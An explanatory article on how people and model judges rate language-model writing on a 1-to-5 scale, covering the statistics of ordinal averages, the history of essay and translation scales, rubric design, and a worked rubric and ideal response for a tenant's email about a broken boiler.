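# Rating the writing of language models from 1 to 5 against an ideal response

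## What a five-point quality rating is

A five-point quality rating is a whole number from 1 to 5 that a person gives to a piece of writing by a language model, where 5 stands for the best answer the request allows. Researchers and companies collect such ratings to find out how good a model's writing is, and sometimes to train the model to write better. They ask people because most writing has no answer key. An ordinary request shows why:

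> Write an email of about 120 words asking my landlord to repair a broken boiler.

A program can count the words, but it can't check the rest against a stored solution, because thousands of different emails would be good answers. One might open with the date the heating failed, and another with a request for an engineer this week. An email that never mentions the boiler is still plainly worse than both, and so is one that threatens court in its first line or runs to 400 words. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) attributes a similar difficulty in judging translations to a set of correct answers that is "large and usually unknown".

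### The basic terms

The *prompt* is the request, and the *response* is the text the model produces. A *rater* is a person who scores responses using a *rubric*, the written instructions on what to score and what each score means. CLASS's *What is a rubric* (1997), a guide for teachers, lists the usual parts: a scale of points, a description of each level, and a choice between one scale for the whole work and a separate scale for each aspect.

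An *overall score* is one number for a whole response, such as an email. A *criterion score* is a number for one aspect of the response, such as clarity or tone, so the same email can get 5 for clarity and 2 for tone. In a *comparison*, the rater decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better, without giving either a number.

A rater also needs something to score against. The *ideal response* is the best answer the prompt allows, and it usually exists only in the rater's head. A *reference answer* is a written answer that the project gives raters as a standard. It doesn't have to be ideal. For example, a project could use a letting agency's stock repair request, even if a careful writer could improve on it.

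Two kinds of software imitate raters. Developers train a *reward model* on human judgments to predict the score or preference a new response would get. A *model judge* is a language model that scores responses using a rubric it receives as an instruction.

### Ordered categories, and what an average assumes

The five scores are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the letters A to E, or the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, would carry the same information. For the boiler email, the step from 2 to 3 might be the difference between an email the tenant cannot send and one that needs only some editing, while the step from 4 to 5 might be a single better-chosen phrase.

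Averaging the ratings treats the gaps between adjacent points on the scale as equal. Suppose model A writes two emails that both score 3, and model B writes two that score 1 and 4. Model A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If the five points were instead labeled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, model A would average 7 and model B would average 8.5, so model B would lead even though the raters' judgments of the emails had not changed.

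Ratings can mislead even when a rater feels the steps between them as equal. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) treat ratings as estimates of what economists call utility, and prove that restricting ratings to whole numbers can by itself reverse a preference. For example, a rater might privately place each email on a line from 0 to 5 and then round up. Two emails from model A, both at 3.1, become 4 and 4. Two emails from model B, at 3.9 and 3.0, become 4 and 3. Model B has the higher private average (3.45 against 3.1) but the lower average rating (3.5 against 4). This can only happen when the true averages are within a point of each other, but that is common because new systems are often small improvements on old ones.

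Averaging over several raters also requires that they agree on which responses are the best and worst possible, and on the value of each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think a translation project can come close to meeting this condition by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation, but that a project on open-ended writing cannot, because good answers vary too much. Defining 5 as the ideal response is an attempt to fix the top of the scale, but it works only to the extent that raters imagine the same ideal.

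Most researchers average ratings anyway. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on generated text treated the steps as equal, and one of them gave a reason. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports means and quotes the methodologist Norman, who held that researchers can do so "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Syiem and Velloso describe this dispute as nearly a century old and don't take a side, but they add that it mainly concerns totals built from several related questions. Researchers largely agree that methods which assume equal steps are wrong for a single question, such as one asking for an overall score.

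An average also hides disagreement. In an example from *LLM-Rubric* (2025), one judge disagrees with a statement and another strongly agrees, so the average is "agree", which neither chose. Likewise, a 1 and a 5 for the same boiler email average to 3. A project loses less information if it reports how many responses received each score and keeps the individual ratings.

### Where ratings enter the training of an assistant

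An assistant begins as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model into InstructGPT, an early assistant. First, people wrote example responses, and the developers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, raters judged several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model responded to further prompts, the reward model scored each response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can use human ratings both to train the reward model and, later, to test whether the finished assistant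 has improved. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that fixed rules can now replace the reward model in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer, but that nobody can easily verify the pace or plot of a story. The quality of the boiler email is similarly hard to verify.

### From school essays to language models

Schools had to rate writing before language models existed. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike, in *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing*, asked readers of the journal *Science* to rank ten specimens of young people's writing and send in the result. His collaborator, M. B. Hillegas, published a finished scale in 1912, made up of sample compositions that each had a value. A teacher graded a new composition by placing it among the samples.

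The two men wanted equal steps on their scale, so they based them on judges' comparisons of samples. Thorndike explains in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* that one unit was the difference in merit that 75 out of 100 expert judges would rank correctly. The results could look odd. When 160 members of a conference of English teachers judged a set of passages, they rated one by the novelist Thackeray level with two by high-school pupils. The judges also disagreed widely. As a group, they rated one college freshman's paragraph at about 7.3, but some ranked it below a specimen worth 4.2, and over a quarter ranked it above one worth 8.2.

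Teachers in Newton, Massachusetts, tried the Hillegas scale and found that it brought their grades closer together, but that its samples were unlike their own pupils' work. They made four scales instead, for description, exposition, argument and narration, which Ballou (1914) describes in *Scales for the Measurement of English Compositions*. Each scale has six compositions by eighth-grade pupils, graded A to F, with a statement of each composition's merits and defects. Ballou included these statements because two people can give a composition the same mark for different qualities, and the sample alone does not show which qualities the mark was based on.

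Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale with no common standard. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven. From the readers' comments, Diederich and colleagues drew five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Vanguri, in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style*, dates the modern rubric from that list, though Ballou's annotated samples also have some claim to being the first. The meaning of "rubric" settled later; in the 1970s, a writer on scoring guides quoted by Suskie (2023) still used the word more narrowly, for a plan concerned mainly with the relevance and content of an examination answer.

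Research on machine translation extended the same task to computer output. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, done for the 1966 ALPAC report, which reviewed the field for the US government, Carroll had 36 raters score sentences from six English versions of a Russian work, three by people and three by machines. His scales had nine points, most of them with a description. Like Thorndike, he designed the steps to be equal, in his case as they appear to a reader. The 18 raters who knew no Russian gave the human versions average intelligibility ratings of 7.36 to 8.30 and the machine versions 4.73 to 5.72. Average reading times were linearly related to the average ratings, which Carroll took as evidence that the steps were equal.

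Later projects defined the levels less carefully. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) reports that the American defence research agency DARPA had evaluators in the 1990s score fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5, with definitions as brief as "much meaning" for a 3. Two five-point scales from the Linguistic Data Consortium then became widely used, according to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016). One of them, for adequacy, measured how much of a reference translation's meaning the machine translation also expressed, an early use of a reference answer.

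WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, started with five-point scales in 2006 and soon gave them up. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) reports that raters found it hard to tell "most meaning" from "much meaning". Freitag and colleagues report that ranking was the official method from 2008 until 2016. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and since 2017 WMT has used a continuous scale of about 100 points.

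Evaluators of automatic summaries kept the five-point scale. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang, 2005) describes an evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where assessors answered five questions about each summary's readability on a scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good". They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary met the reader's need for information. For this second rating, they had to use every score at least once per topic. A 5 therefore marked the top of a batch, however weak the batch, and Dang warned against adding the raw scores across topics. If a 5 instead stands for the ideal response, a batch of ten poor boiler emails may contain no 5. *SummEval* (2020) had judges score each summary from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence.

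OpenAI trained reward models on comparisons and used ratings to evaluate the resulting language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries, then used ratings from 1 to 7 to evaluate the results. Summaries from the larger model earned a 7 for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for summaries written by people. For InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 in the evaluations, a scale much like the five-point one, but the reward model learned from rankings of four to nine responses to a prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, so this method collected comparisons quickly.

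### Present practice

People still write rubrics and score samples. Under the guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters see six summaries in random order, without knowing which system produced which. They score each summary on four criteria, using descriptions of the scores, and then rank all six. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark errors and give overall scores for accuracy and for fluency, and the researchers average the two scores.

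Human judgment also remains part of training. Wang and colleagues had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions make comparisons for about 40,000 samples. They asked for relevant degrees for scientific tasks and software engineering experience for code, and did not let annotators use language models. They observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest models.

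Language models now do much of the scoring, though nobody seems to have published a count of what share. Two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was much less accurate than the best reward models. The instructions given to model judges often come from older projects that used human raters. *SCALES* (2026) includes a template, apparently meant for a model judge, with slots for a news article and a summary and a request for only a score from 1 to 5. Its passage on fluency warns against capitalization errors and "obviously ungrammatical sentences", and it tells the reader to keep the document open while reviewing. NIST's assessors worked from the same wording on fluency in 2005.

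## Writing the five levels of the scale

The numbers 1 to 5 mean little until a rubric gives each one a *level description*, a sentence or two on what a response must do to earn that score. Without descriptions, raters rely on general impressions, which irrelevant details can sway. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* describes an experiment by a researcher named Quinn in which teachers assessed a second-grader's story. Half of the copies mentioned a brother called Dashawn, to suggest a Black writer, and half a brother called Connor, to suggest a white one. When teachers judged only whether the story was below, at or above grade level, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to place the Dashawn copy at grade level. The difference nearly disappeared when they used a scoring rubric. The experiment compared a vague question with a complete rubric, so it can't show which part of the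 rubric helped.

### One overall score or several criterion scores

Raters can give a response an overall score, a set of criterion scores, or both. Researchers on essay marking call overall scoring "holistic" and criterion scoring "analytic". Criterion scores show developers which aspect of a model's writing to fix, whereas an overall 3 could come from almost any fault. Overall scoring takes less work. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024), a paper on scoring language learners, cites earlier research that found overall scoring quicker, less demanding and easier to train people for. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency for higher education, describes criterion rubrics as often more accurate for judging individuals, and overall rubrics as easier and cheaper for large assessments that only need results for a whole population. By the same reasoning, a project that only wants to know which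 of two models writes better can manage with overall scores.

A rater's impression of one criterion can also affect the scores for others. Because of this *halo effect*, a text with good vocabulary may get a higher score for grammar than it deserves. The layout of a rubric may contribute to the effect. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) describes a writing rubric rebuilt around differences visible in pupils' work, with seven levels for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. According to Suskie, raters then judged each criterion more independently. Criteria therefore don't all need five levels, and spelling in a 120-word email may need only three.

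*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how much criterion scores add to an overall score. Its dataset, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, contains 21,362 responses that raters scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with helpfulness as the overall score. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall exactly together. A halo effect could produce that figure, but so could the fact that a wrong answer rarely helps anyone. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict all five scores and tested how often it scored the better of two responses higher. A weighted sum of the five predictions was right 92.0 per cent of the time, and predicted helpfulness alone was only about one percentage point less accurate.

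Studies of essay marking conflict on whether raters agree more when they give one overall score or when they score each criterion separately. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* cites a 2002 textbook by Weigle for the claim that agreement is generally higher with overall scoring, but Weigle's own comparison rates criterion scales as more reliable. In *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics*, which covers 325 marks for medical students' research manuscripts, markers differed by 6.63 on average with overall rubrics and by 3.46 with criterion rubrics. The share of manuscripts that needed an adjudicator fell from 18.7 to 6.8 per cent. But the markers may simply have been improving, because the gap between them shrank throughout the study. It fell from 8.04 to 5.60 while the school used overall rubrics, from 2016 to 2018, and then only to 5.04 in 2019,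 the first of three years with criterion rubrics.

*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) came closer to a fair test, because each assessor gave the same essay both an overall score and a criterion score. The two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones did. However, assessors almost certainly remembered one score when giving the other, which would tend to hide any difference between the methods.

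Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, found 66 per cent agreement with "analytic" grading and 46 per cent with "holistic" grading among 24 teachers. The terms have a different meaning in that study: the analytic group graded four assignments one by one over a semester before settling on a final grade, and the holistic group saw all the work at once. The result favors breaking a large judgment into smaller ones, but the study didn't test separate scores for the aspects of one text. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, examined 63 higher-education studies and could not establish whether any design works best everywhere, because the studies described their rubrics too inconsistently.

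The intended use of the scores is a better guide than this evidence for choosing between an overall score and criterion scores. An overall score is enough if the project will only use one number, and criterion scores are worth the extra work if somebody will act on them. An author who chooses an overall score should still name every quality that should count toward it. *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* found that raters who gave one score to an essay noticed all aspects of the writing but justified the score mainly by the essay's content and organization. Raters of the boiler email could likewise notice a rude tone and leave it out of the score.

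### How many points

A longer scale can record finer differences, but only if raters can tell neighboring levels apart. Raters at WMT had trouble doing this with five levels. Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?* warns instructors that graders become less consistent with each other as the number of levels rises. TESOL's *Build Better Rubrics*, written for teachers of English, recommends five or six levels and three or four criteria, but this is practical advice and isn't based on an experiment.

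*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items on all three scales. The items, 25 from each of six test collections, included summaries, answers to open-ended questions and sentences that might be toxic. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match exactly. It falls when raters order the items differently and also when some raters score consistently lower than others.

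| Scale | Among the people | Among the models | People's average against models' average | The same, for open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

People and models matched best on the 0–5 scale, but this doesn't show that people agree best on five whole points. Raters could use fractions such as 3.7, so even the shortest scale had far more than six values. Both groups were reliable on every scale. On open-ended questions, the items most like a request for an email, people and models matched best on the 0–10 scale, but there were only 25 such items.

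The high reliability figures for people are also for the average of twelve raters. Under the paper's formulas, they imply that one rater's reliability is about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100. A project with one rater per response should expect reliability closer to these lower figures.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared a scale of fixed points, often called a Likert scale, with other ways of judging. Crowd workers assessed the readability and coherence of replies that three models had written in 50 Reddit conversations. There were four groups of 40 workers:

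- One group scored each reply from 1 to 6.
- Two groups gave each reply a number relative to a reference answer written by a person. One group saw the reference answer valued at 100, and the other saw a value that a program had calculated.
- One group ranked the replies from best to worst.

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that the six-point Likert scale produced the lowest consistency and agreement, but their figures support only the part about agreement. For readability, agreement was 0.59 on the six-point scale and between 0.75 and 0.95 in the other groups. For coherence, it was 0.77, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 in the other groups. Their consistency measure ignores differences in *severity*, a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others for the same work. On that measure, the six-point scale scored 0.75 for readability, the same as ranking, and 0.83 for coherence, higher than both ranking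 and the calculated reference value. The six-point raters mostly differed in severity, which better level descriptions might reduce.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because all four groups saw the reference answer but only the groups with an open-ended scale saw a value attached to it. Seeing that value may have made the ratings worse. Scores for readability and coherence correlated at only 0.1 on the six-point scale, but at 0.79 and 0.77 in the groups that saw a value. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that those raters stayed close to the number they had seen, which would raise agreement without improving their judgment.

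Raters may also use only two of the five points. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) scored questions about research papers, some written by human reviewers and some by models, from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the work, over 85 per cent of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the team switched to yes-or-no criteria. The raters were the researchers, so outsiders might have used the scale differently. But a yes-or-no criterion suits questions such as whether a reviewer's question points to a particular result in a paper, or whether an email mentions the boiler, better than five levels do, because there are few natural halfway points.

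### The middle and the top of the scale

On a five-point scale, raters can give a 3 to average responses, to responses that are half excellent and half poor, and to responses they don't know how to judge. A scale with an even number of levels has no midpoint, so raters have to lean one way. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces one such scale, the six-point marking instructions for ASAP, a public collection of school essays. Keeping the midpoint is common practice, but none of the experiments above compared an odd scale with an even one. The scale's author can make a 3 more useful by describing it in terms of something raters can observe, and by giving raters a separate place to record doubt. HelpSteer2's raters, for example, marked their confidence on a separate three-point scale.

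Responses that fall between two levels also need a rule. In *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators scored essays in half points. They gave 58.8 per cent of the essays the same overall score and were half a point apart on another 36.0 per cent. When an essay came close to earning a 3, they disagreed over whether to give it 3 or 2.5, until they agreed to give the nearest score. Raters who use only whole numbers can still be unsure which of two levels to choose.

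The top score can be defined as either "cannot be improved" or "fully does the job". Raters can check the second more easily, by going through what the user asked for. But good models soon get the top score on nearly everything, and the criterion then can't help developers choose between them. HelpSteer2's coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and Wang and colleagues concluded that writing coherently was no longer a challenge for the stronger models.

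Defining a 5 as "cannot be improved" separates it from a response that is merely good, but some raters may never give a 5, while others may give one to any response without a visible fault. A practical safeguard is to require raters who choose a 4 over a 5 to name a specific change that would make the response better for the user. What earns a 5 then also depends on the prompt, since the perfect answer to some prompts is a single word.

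### General wording, specific wording and samples

Stanford University's *Rubric Design* distinguishes rubrics written for one assignment from generic rubrics used for many. Large rating projects nearly have to use a generic rubric. HelpSteer2, for example, has 10,681 prompts, which is too many to write a rubric for each by hand. Raters also learn a generic rubric once and can then apply it to a poem or an email.

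General levels can be vague about what a prompt requires. Some annotators for *ICLE++* gave high scores to essays that stuck to one component of what they were scoring, while others required an essay to cover every component and nothing else. Similarly, a rater could decide that an email "addresses the request" when it describes the broken boiler at length but never asks for a repair. A prompt-specific rubric can require both the description of the fault and the request for a repair. For many projects, the sensible compromise is to use general levels and add a short list of what the response to each prompt must contain. The teachers of Newton made a similar compromise when they wrote one scale for each kind of composition.

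Sample responses fix the meaning of words such as "mostly" and "minor". Under ASAP's instructions, a committee of expert readers picks "anchor papers" for each score, and scorers rely on them heavily. According to the instructions, the list of features for each level can't perfectly describe every response that belongs there. Samples also help in writing the scale, and Stanford University suggests looking at several excellent pieces before listing the qualities of good writing.

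If each level has only one sample, raters may reward emails that resemble it on the surface. Including two samples that earned the same score for different reasons, each with a note on its faults, makes this less likely. Ballou added such notes in 1914 for much the same reason.

### The HelpSteer2 rubric, level by level

HelpSteer2's scale runs from 0 to 4, so adding one to each score converts it to a 1 to 5 scale. The levels are paraphrased below.

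| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Very useful and fully in the spirit of the request | Accurate, with nothing necessary left out | Clear and consistent throughout | Language of a professional in the field | Long or wordy for this prompt |
| 3 | Useful, but could be better | Accurate apart from small omissions, and not misleading | Confusing in one or two places | Language of a university student of the subject | Fairly long, but not yet exhaustive |
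| 2 | Partly useful, but falls short of the user's goal | Right and wrong information together, or some details missing | Some contradictions or passages that are hard to follow | Suits readers who finished high school | Neither long nor short |
| 1 | Nearly useless, apart from some small part | Mostly wrong or incomplete | Hard to follow, with a few clear parts | Suits readers with some schooling | Short, but could be shorter |
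| 0 | Useless, because it misses the point | Entirely wrong, or irrelevant | Impossible to understand | Suits everyone, including children | As short as possible |

Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not for complexity and verbosity, which describe style. Averaging all five would therefore be misleading, as two scored samples in the guidelines show. In one, the response "No" to a yes-or-no question about a paragraph gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. In the other, the prompt asks for a list of eczema treatments in a set format. The response uses the wrong bullet mark and breaks off in the middle of a word, and its scores, in the same order, are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The faultless "No" would average 2.4 and the flawed list 3.6.

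The guidelines also include a second response to the yes-or-no question, a correct full sentence. It scores 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness, so the top level for helpfulness can depend on answering in the form the user wanted.

The helpfulness levels differ mainly by degree, from not at all to extremely, so raters have to decide for themselves where "partly" ends and "mostly" begins. The correctness levels are easier to apply because they include things a rater can look for. For example, a response with misleading information can't get a 3. Raters also use checkboxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information to support the score, and they rate safety separately as pass or fail.

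Wang and colleagues had to clarify the guidelines during the project because raters were unsure whether coherence covered earlier parts of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Agreement rose after these clarifications and several other changes, so the rise can't be attributed to the clearer wording alone.

### The instruction-backtranslation rubric, level by level

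Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, wrote their five-point rubric for a model judge. The team, at Meta, wanted a large supply of training examples without paying people to write them. They took about 502,000 passages from web pages and had a model guess, for each one, a prompt that the passage would answer. A model judge then scored every pair of prompt and passage:

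- **5:** A perfect answer from an AI assistant. Every sentence serves the request, and the answer is knowledgeable, well written, engaging and insightful.
- **4:** A complete, clear and well-organized answer in an assistant's voice, with small improvements still possible. It might be more concise, for example.
- **3:** A helpful answer that covers the basic requests but sounds like someone other than an assistant, such as a blogger giving personal opinions.
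- **2:** An answer that covers most of the requests without dealing directly with the question. It might outline a method when the user wanted the solution.
- **1:** An incomplete, vague or irrelevant answer, or one that isn't quite what the user asked for. The examples include advertising, missing content and an opening sentence that repeats the question.

On this scale, the step from 2 to 3 is about completeness, but the step from 3 to 4 is mainly about whose voice the text is in. That made sense for sorting web pages, where a good passage often still reads like a blog post. Only 41,821 pairs, about 8 per cent, scored at least 4.5. Training on such high-scoring pairs improved the model, and adding more of them improved it further, but adding unselected pairs did not.

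It would cause trouble as a rubric for people rating an assistant. A complete but clumsy email fits no level, because a 3 is for text in another voice and a 4 allows only small faults. Personal experience from a blog post appears under both 1 and 3. A literal-minded rater could give a flawless boiler email a 3 because it has to be in the tenant's voice, or withhold a 5 because a repair request shows no expert knowledge and isn't engaging. A top level of this kind describes impressive writing rather than the best answer the prompt allows.

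### A rubric for the boiler email

The following rubric uses an overall score in whole numbers and prompt-specific wording. Raters first read what each of six qualities means for this email:

- **Purpose:** The landlord learns that the boiler is broken and that the tenant wants it repaired.
- **Clarity:** The landlord understands every sentence on the first reading.
- **Concision:** The email has between 100 and 140 words and no padding.
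- **Order:** The problem and the request come before any background.
- **Tone:** The email is polite and firm, as suits a tenant who needs something done.
- **Correctness:** The language has no errors, and the email contains no invented facts. A blank for the date or the tenant's name is fine.

| Score | Level description | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The tenant could send the email after filling in any blanks. The rater can't name a change that would improve it in any of the six qualities. | It gives the fault and the date in the first sentence, asks for an engineer this week, and ends with a blank for a phone number. |
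| 4 | The tenant could send it after filling in any blanks, but the rater can name one or two small improvements. | The same email, with a last sentence that repeats the request. |
| 3 | The email reports the fault and asks for the repair, but the tenant would want to edit it first. One of the other qualities has a clear fault. | The same content in 180 words. |
| 2 | The landlord could work out what the tenant wants, but the tenant would have to rewrite most of the email. It has clear faults in several qualities, or one serious fault. | It threatens court in the first line and then asks for the repair. |
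| 1 | The tenant can't use the email, because it leaves out the boiler or the repair, or makes no sense. | It complains politely about a cold flat and never mentions the boiler. |

Most of the levels differ in what the tenant would have to do next with the email. The tenant would send a 4 or a 5, edit a 3, rewrite a 2 and throw away a 1. These actions are easier for raters to picture than "good" or "fair", and raters can use them to choose a score when an email seems to fit two levels. If the tenant could send the email as it is, it gets a 4 rather than a 5 when the rater can name an improvement.

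Purpose also matters more than the other qualities, since an email that omits the boiler gets a 1 however well it reads. Averaging six criterion scores would hide that failure, because a 1 for purpose and 5s for the other five qualities average 4.3.

The word limits are arbitrary, and so is the line between one clear fault and several. To reuse the rubric for a different prompt, an author could keep the steps (send, edit, rewrite, discard) and replace the list of qualities and the samples. The steps also need replacing if the prompt asks for a story or an explanation, since nobody sends those.

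Nobody has tested this rubric, so a project should first have several people score perhaps twenty emails of very mixed quality and count how often they use each level. A cluster of 1s and 5s like the one Sharma and colleagues found would mean either that the middle descriptions need work or that the emails really were all excellent or useless.

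## Working out the ideal response to a prompt

Under the boiler rubric, an email gets a 5 if the tenant could send it and the rater can't name a change that would improve it. To look for such a change, the rater needs some idea of the ideal response, which sets the top of the scale separately for each prompt.

If the tenant had asked only for a subject line, "Broken boiler: repair needed" could earn a 5, since a paragraph would be harder to use. As a response to the original prompt, which asked for an email, the same line would get a 2, because the landlord could work out what it means but the tenant would have to write nearly all of the email.

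Comparing each response with an ideal also keeps raters from grading on a curve. Suppose four models each write a tenant's email about a boiler. If the tenant would have to edit even the best email, it gets a 3 and none gets a 5. If all four are ready to send and the rater can't improve any of them, they all get a 5. A project can therefore compare this month's average with last year's, as long as the raters' ideals haven't changed.

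The best response a prompt allows may still be incomplete. The model doesn't know when the boiler failed, so the ideal email leaves a blank for the date. For some prompts, the best response is to admit that an answer isn't possible. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that most of the experts testing a system that answers questions about research papers preferred it to admit its limits rather than attempt an answer that might be unreliable.

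### Five questions about the boiler email

A rater can work out the ideal response by answering five questions about the prompt before reading any responses. The answers below are for the boiler email.

1. **Who will read it, and what should happen next?** The landlord will read it and should arrange a repair. The landlord may also forward it to a letting agent or an engineer, so it should make sense to someone who has never seen the flat. The tenant probably wants to stay on good terms with the landlord as well as get the heating back.
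2. **What does the prompt require?** It asks for an email, a length, a report of the fault and a request for a repair. Other requirements follow from the situation. The email has to be in the tenant's voice, and it can't include facts that the tenant never supplied.
3. **What would a good writer add or leave out?** A good writer would say when the boiler failed and when somebody can let an engineer in, because the landlord would otherwise have to write back and ask. The same writer would leave out threats, old complaints and an account of how boilers work.
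4. **How long should it be?** Here the prompt gives the answer, and the rubric allows 100 to 140 words. If the prompt gave no length, the rater could ask which sentences the landlord would miss if they were gone.
5. **Which different responses would be equally good?** The email could open with the fault or with the request. It could be formal or friendly, and it could propose a day for the visit or ask the landlord to choose one.

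*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Chinese writing tasks, gives model judges a list of questions about letters. These include whether the tone suits the recipient and the purpose, and whether the letter makes a request, notification or suggestion clear. Such questions help with the first three steps, but a general list can't include the details of a particular prompt, such as the need to let an engineer in.

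The answers to the five questions could lead to this email:

> Dear [name],
>
> The boiler at [address] stopped working on [date]. Please could you send a heating engineer to repair it this week?
>
> The fault is [symptoms and any error code]. It may help to pass this on to the engineer, so that they can bring the right parts.
>
> I can be at home to let someone in on [days and times]. My number is [phone number] if you or the engineer would like to arrange a visit directly.
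>
> If the repair is likely to take more than a few days, please let me know, so that we can agree on temporary heating in the meantime.
>
> Thank you for your help.
>
> Kind regards,
> [name]

The email above is about 115 words long and meets the rubric's requirements, but many other emails could also earn a 5. A tenant on first-name terms with the landlord might prefer a warmer version that leaves out temporary heating and asks which day would suit. A rater who marked that version down for differing from the one above would be scoring resemblance rather than quality. The fifth question is there to prevent this, but it is probably the one that raters in a hurry are most tempted to skip.

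### Imagining the standard, writing it down or supplying it

The rater can keep the ideal response in mind or write it down before reading any responses, or the project can supply a reference answer. These methods differ mainly in who works out the ideal response and whether anyone else can check it.

| Method | Cost | Main risks | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater imagines the ideal | A little thought for each prompt | Raters imagine different ideals, and a rater's ideal can shift unnoticed | Many short, varied prompts with few responses each |
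| The rater writes it down first | A few minutes for each prompt | The rater may become attached to one version | Prompts with several responses, and the training of new raters |
| The project supplies a reference answer | Expert drafting and review before rating begins | Raters may treat it as a template, or it may be flawed | Specialist prompts that many raters will score |

Imagining the ideal response is the quickest method and takes almost no extra time. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a version of it with crowd workers who scored responses from 1 to 5. Raters had to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves, and to check that they understood it and how they expected the chatbot to respond before they read the responses. This method leaves no record of what each rater imagined, so if two raters give the same email a 3 and a 5, nobody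 can tell whether they had different ideals or read the email differently.

A rater's idea of the ideal response can also shift during the work. The experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* adjusted their expectations over a session as they learned what the system could and couldn't do. That is sensible for someone learning to use a tool, but a rater who did the same could start giving a 5 to the best response a particular model can produce, and two models of different quality could then receive the same scores. The study wasn't about five-point ratings, so it doesn't show how much scores would change.

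A rater who writes the ideal down can notice such a shift by going back to the note. Four lines are enough for most prompts: what the response must contain, what would make it better, what would make it worse and what is free to vary. A full draft takes longer and can make the rater fond of a particular opening or turn of phrase. But drafting can reveal problems that a note doesn't. For example, the rater may find that the fault, the access times, a phone number and a polite closing don't fit into 120 words.

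A project has to pay for reference answers before rating starts, and they cost more the more checking it wants. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), experts with at least five years of relevant experience drafted the answers, and at least two more experts reviewed each one for accuracy, completeness and clarity. At three experts per prompt, a dataset the size of HelpSteer2 (10,681 prompts) would need more than 32,000 expert drafts and reviews. The expense limits even well-funded projects. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions for language models, but obtained ideal answers for only 33 of them.

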